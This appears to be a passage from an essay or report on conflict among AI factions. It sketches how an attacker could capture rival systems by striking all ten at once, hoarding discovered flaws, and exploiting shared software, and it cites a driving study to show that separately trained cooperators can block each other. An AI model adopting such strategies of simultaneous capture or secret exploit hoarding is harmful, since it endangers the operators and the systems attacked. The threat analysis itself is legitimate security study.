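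The attacker can avoid this by striking all ten at once. Warnings then come too late, and the attacker captures eight on average, whatever the others have agreed to do. It would need to prepare ten attacks without anyone noticing, which is easier if all ten rivals run the same software. A faction that finds a flaw may also prefer to keep it secret so it can use it in its own attacks, as intelligence agencies do.

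Partners willing to cooperate can still get in each other's way. Hammond and colleagues trained one AI driver on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles and another on Indian ones. The two moved to opposite sides of the road to make way, and blocked the emergency vehicle in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Factions that had trained separately could fail similarly during an attack, especially if they had only seconds to agree on who should disconnect which machines.
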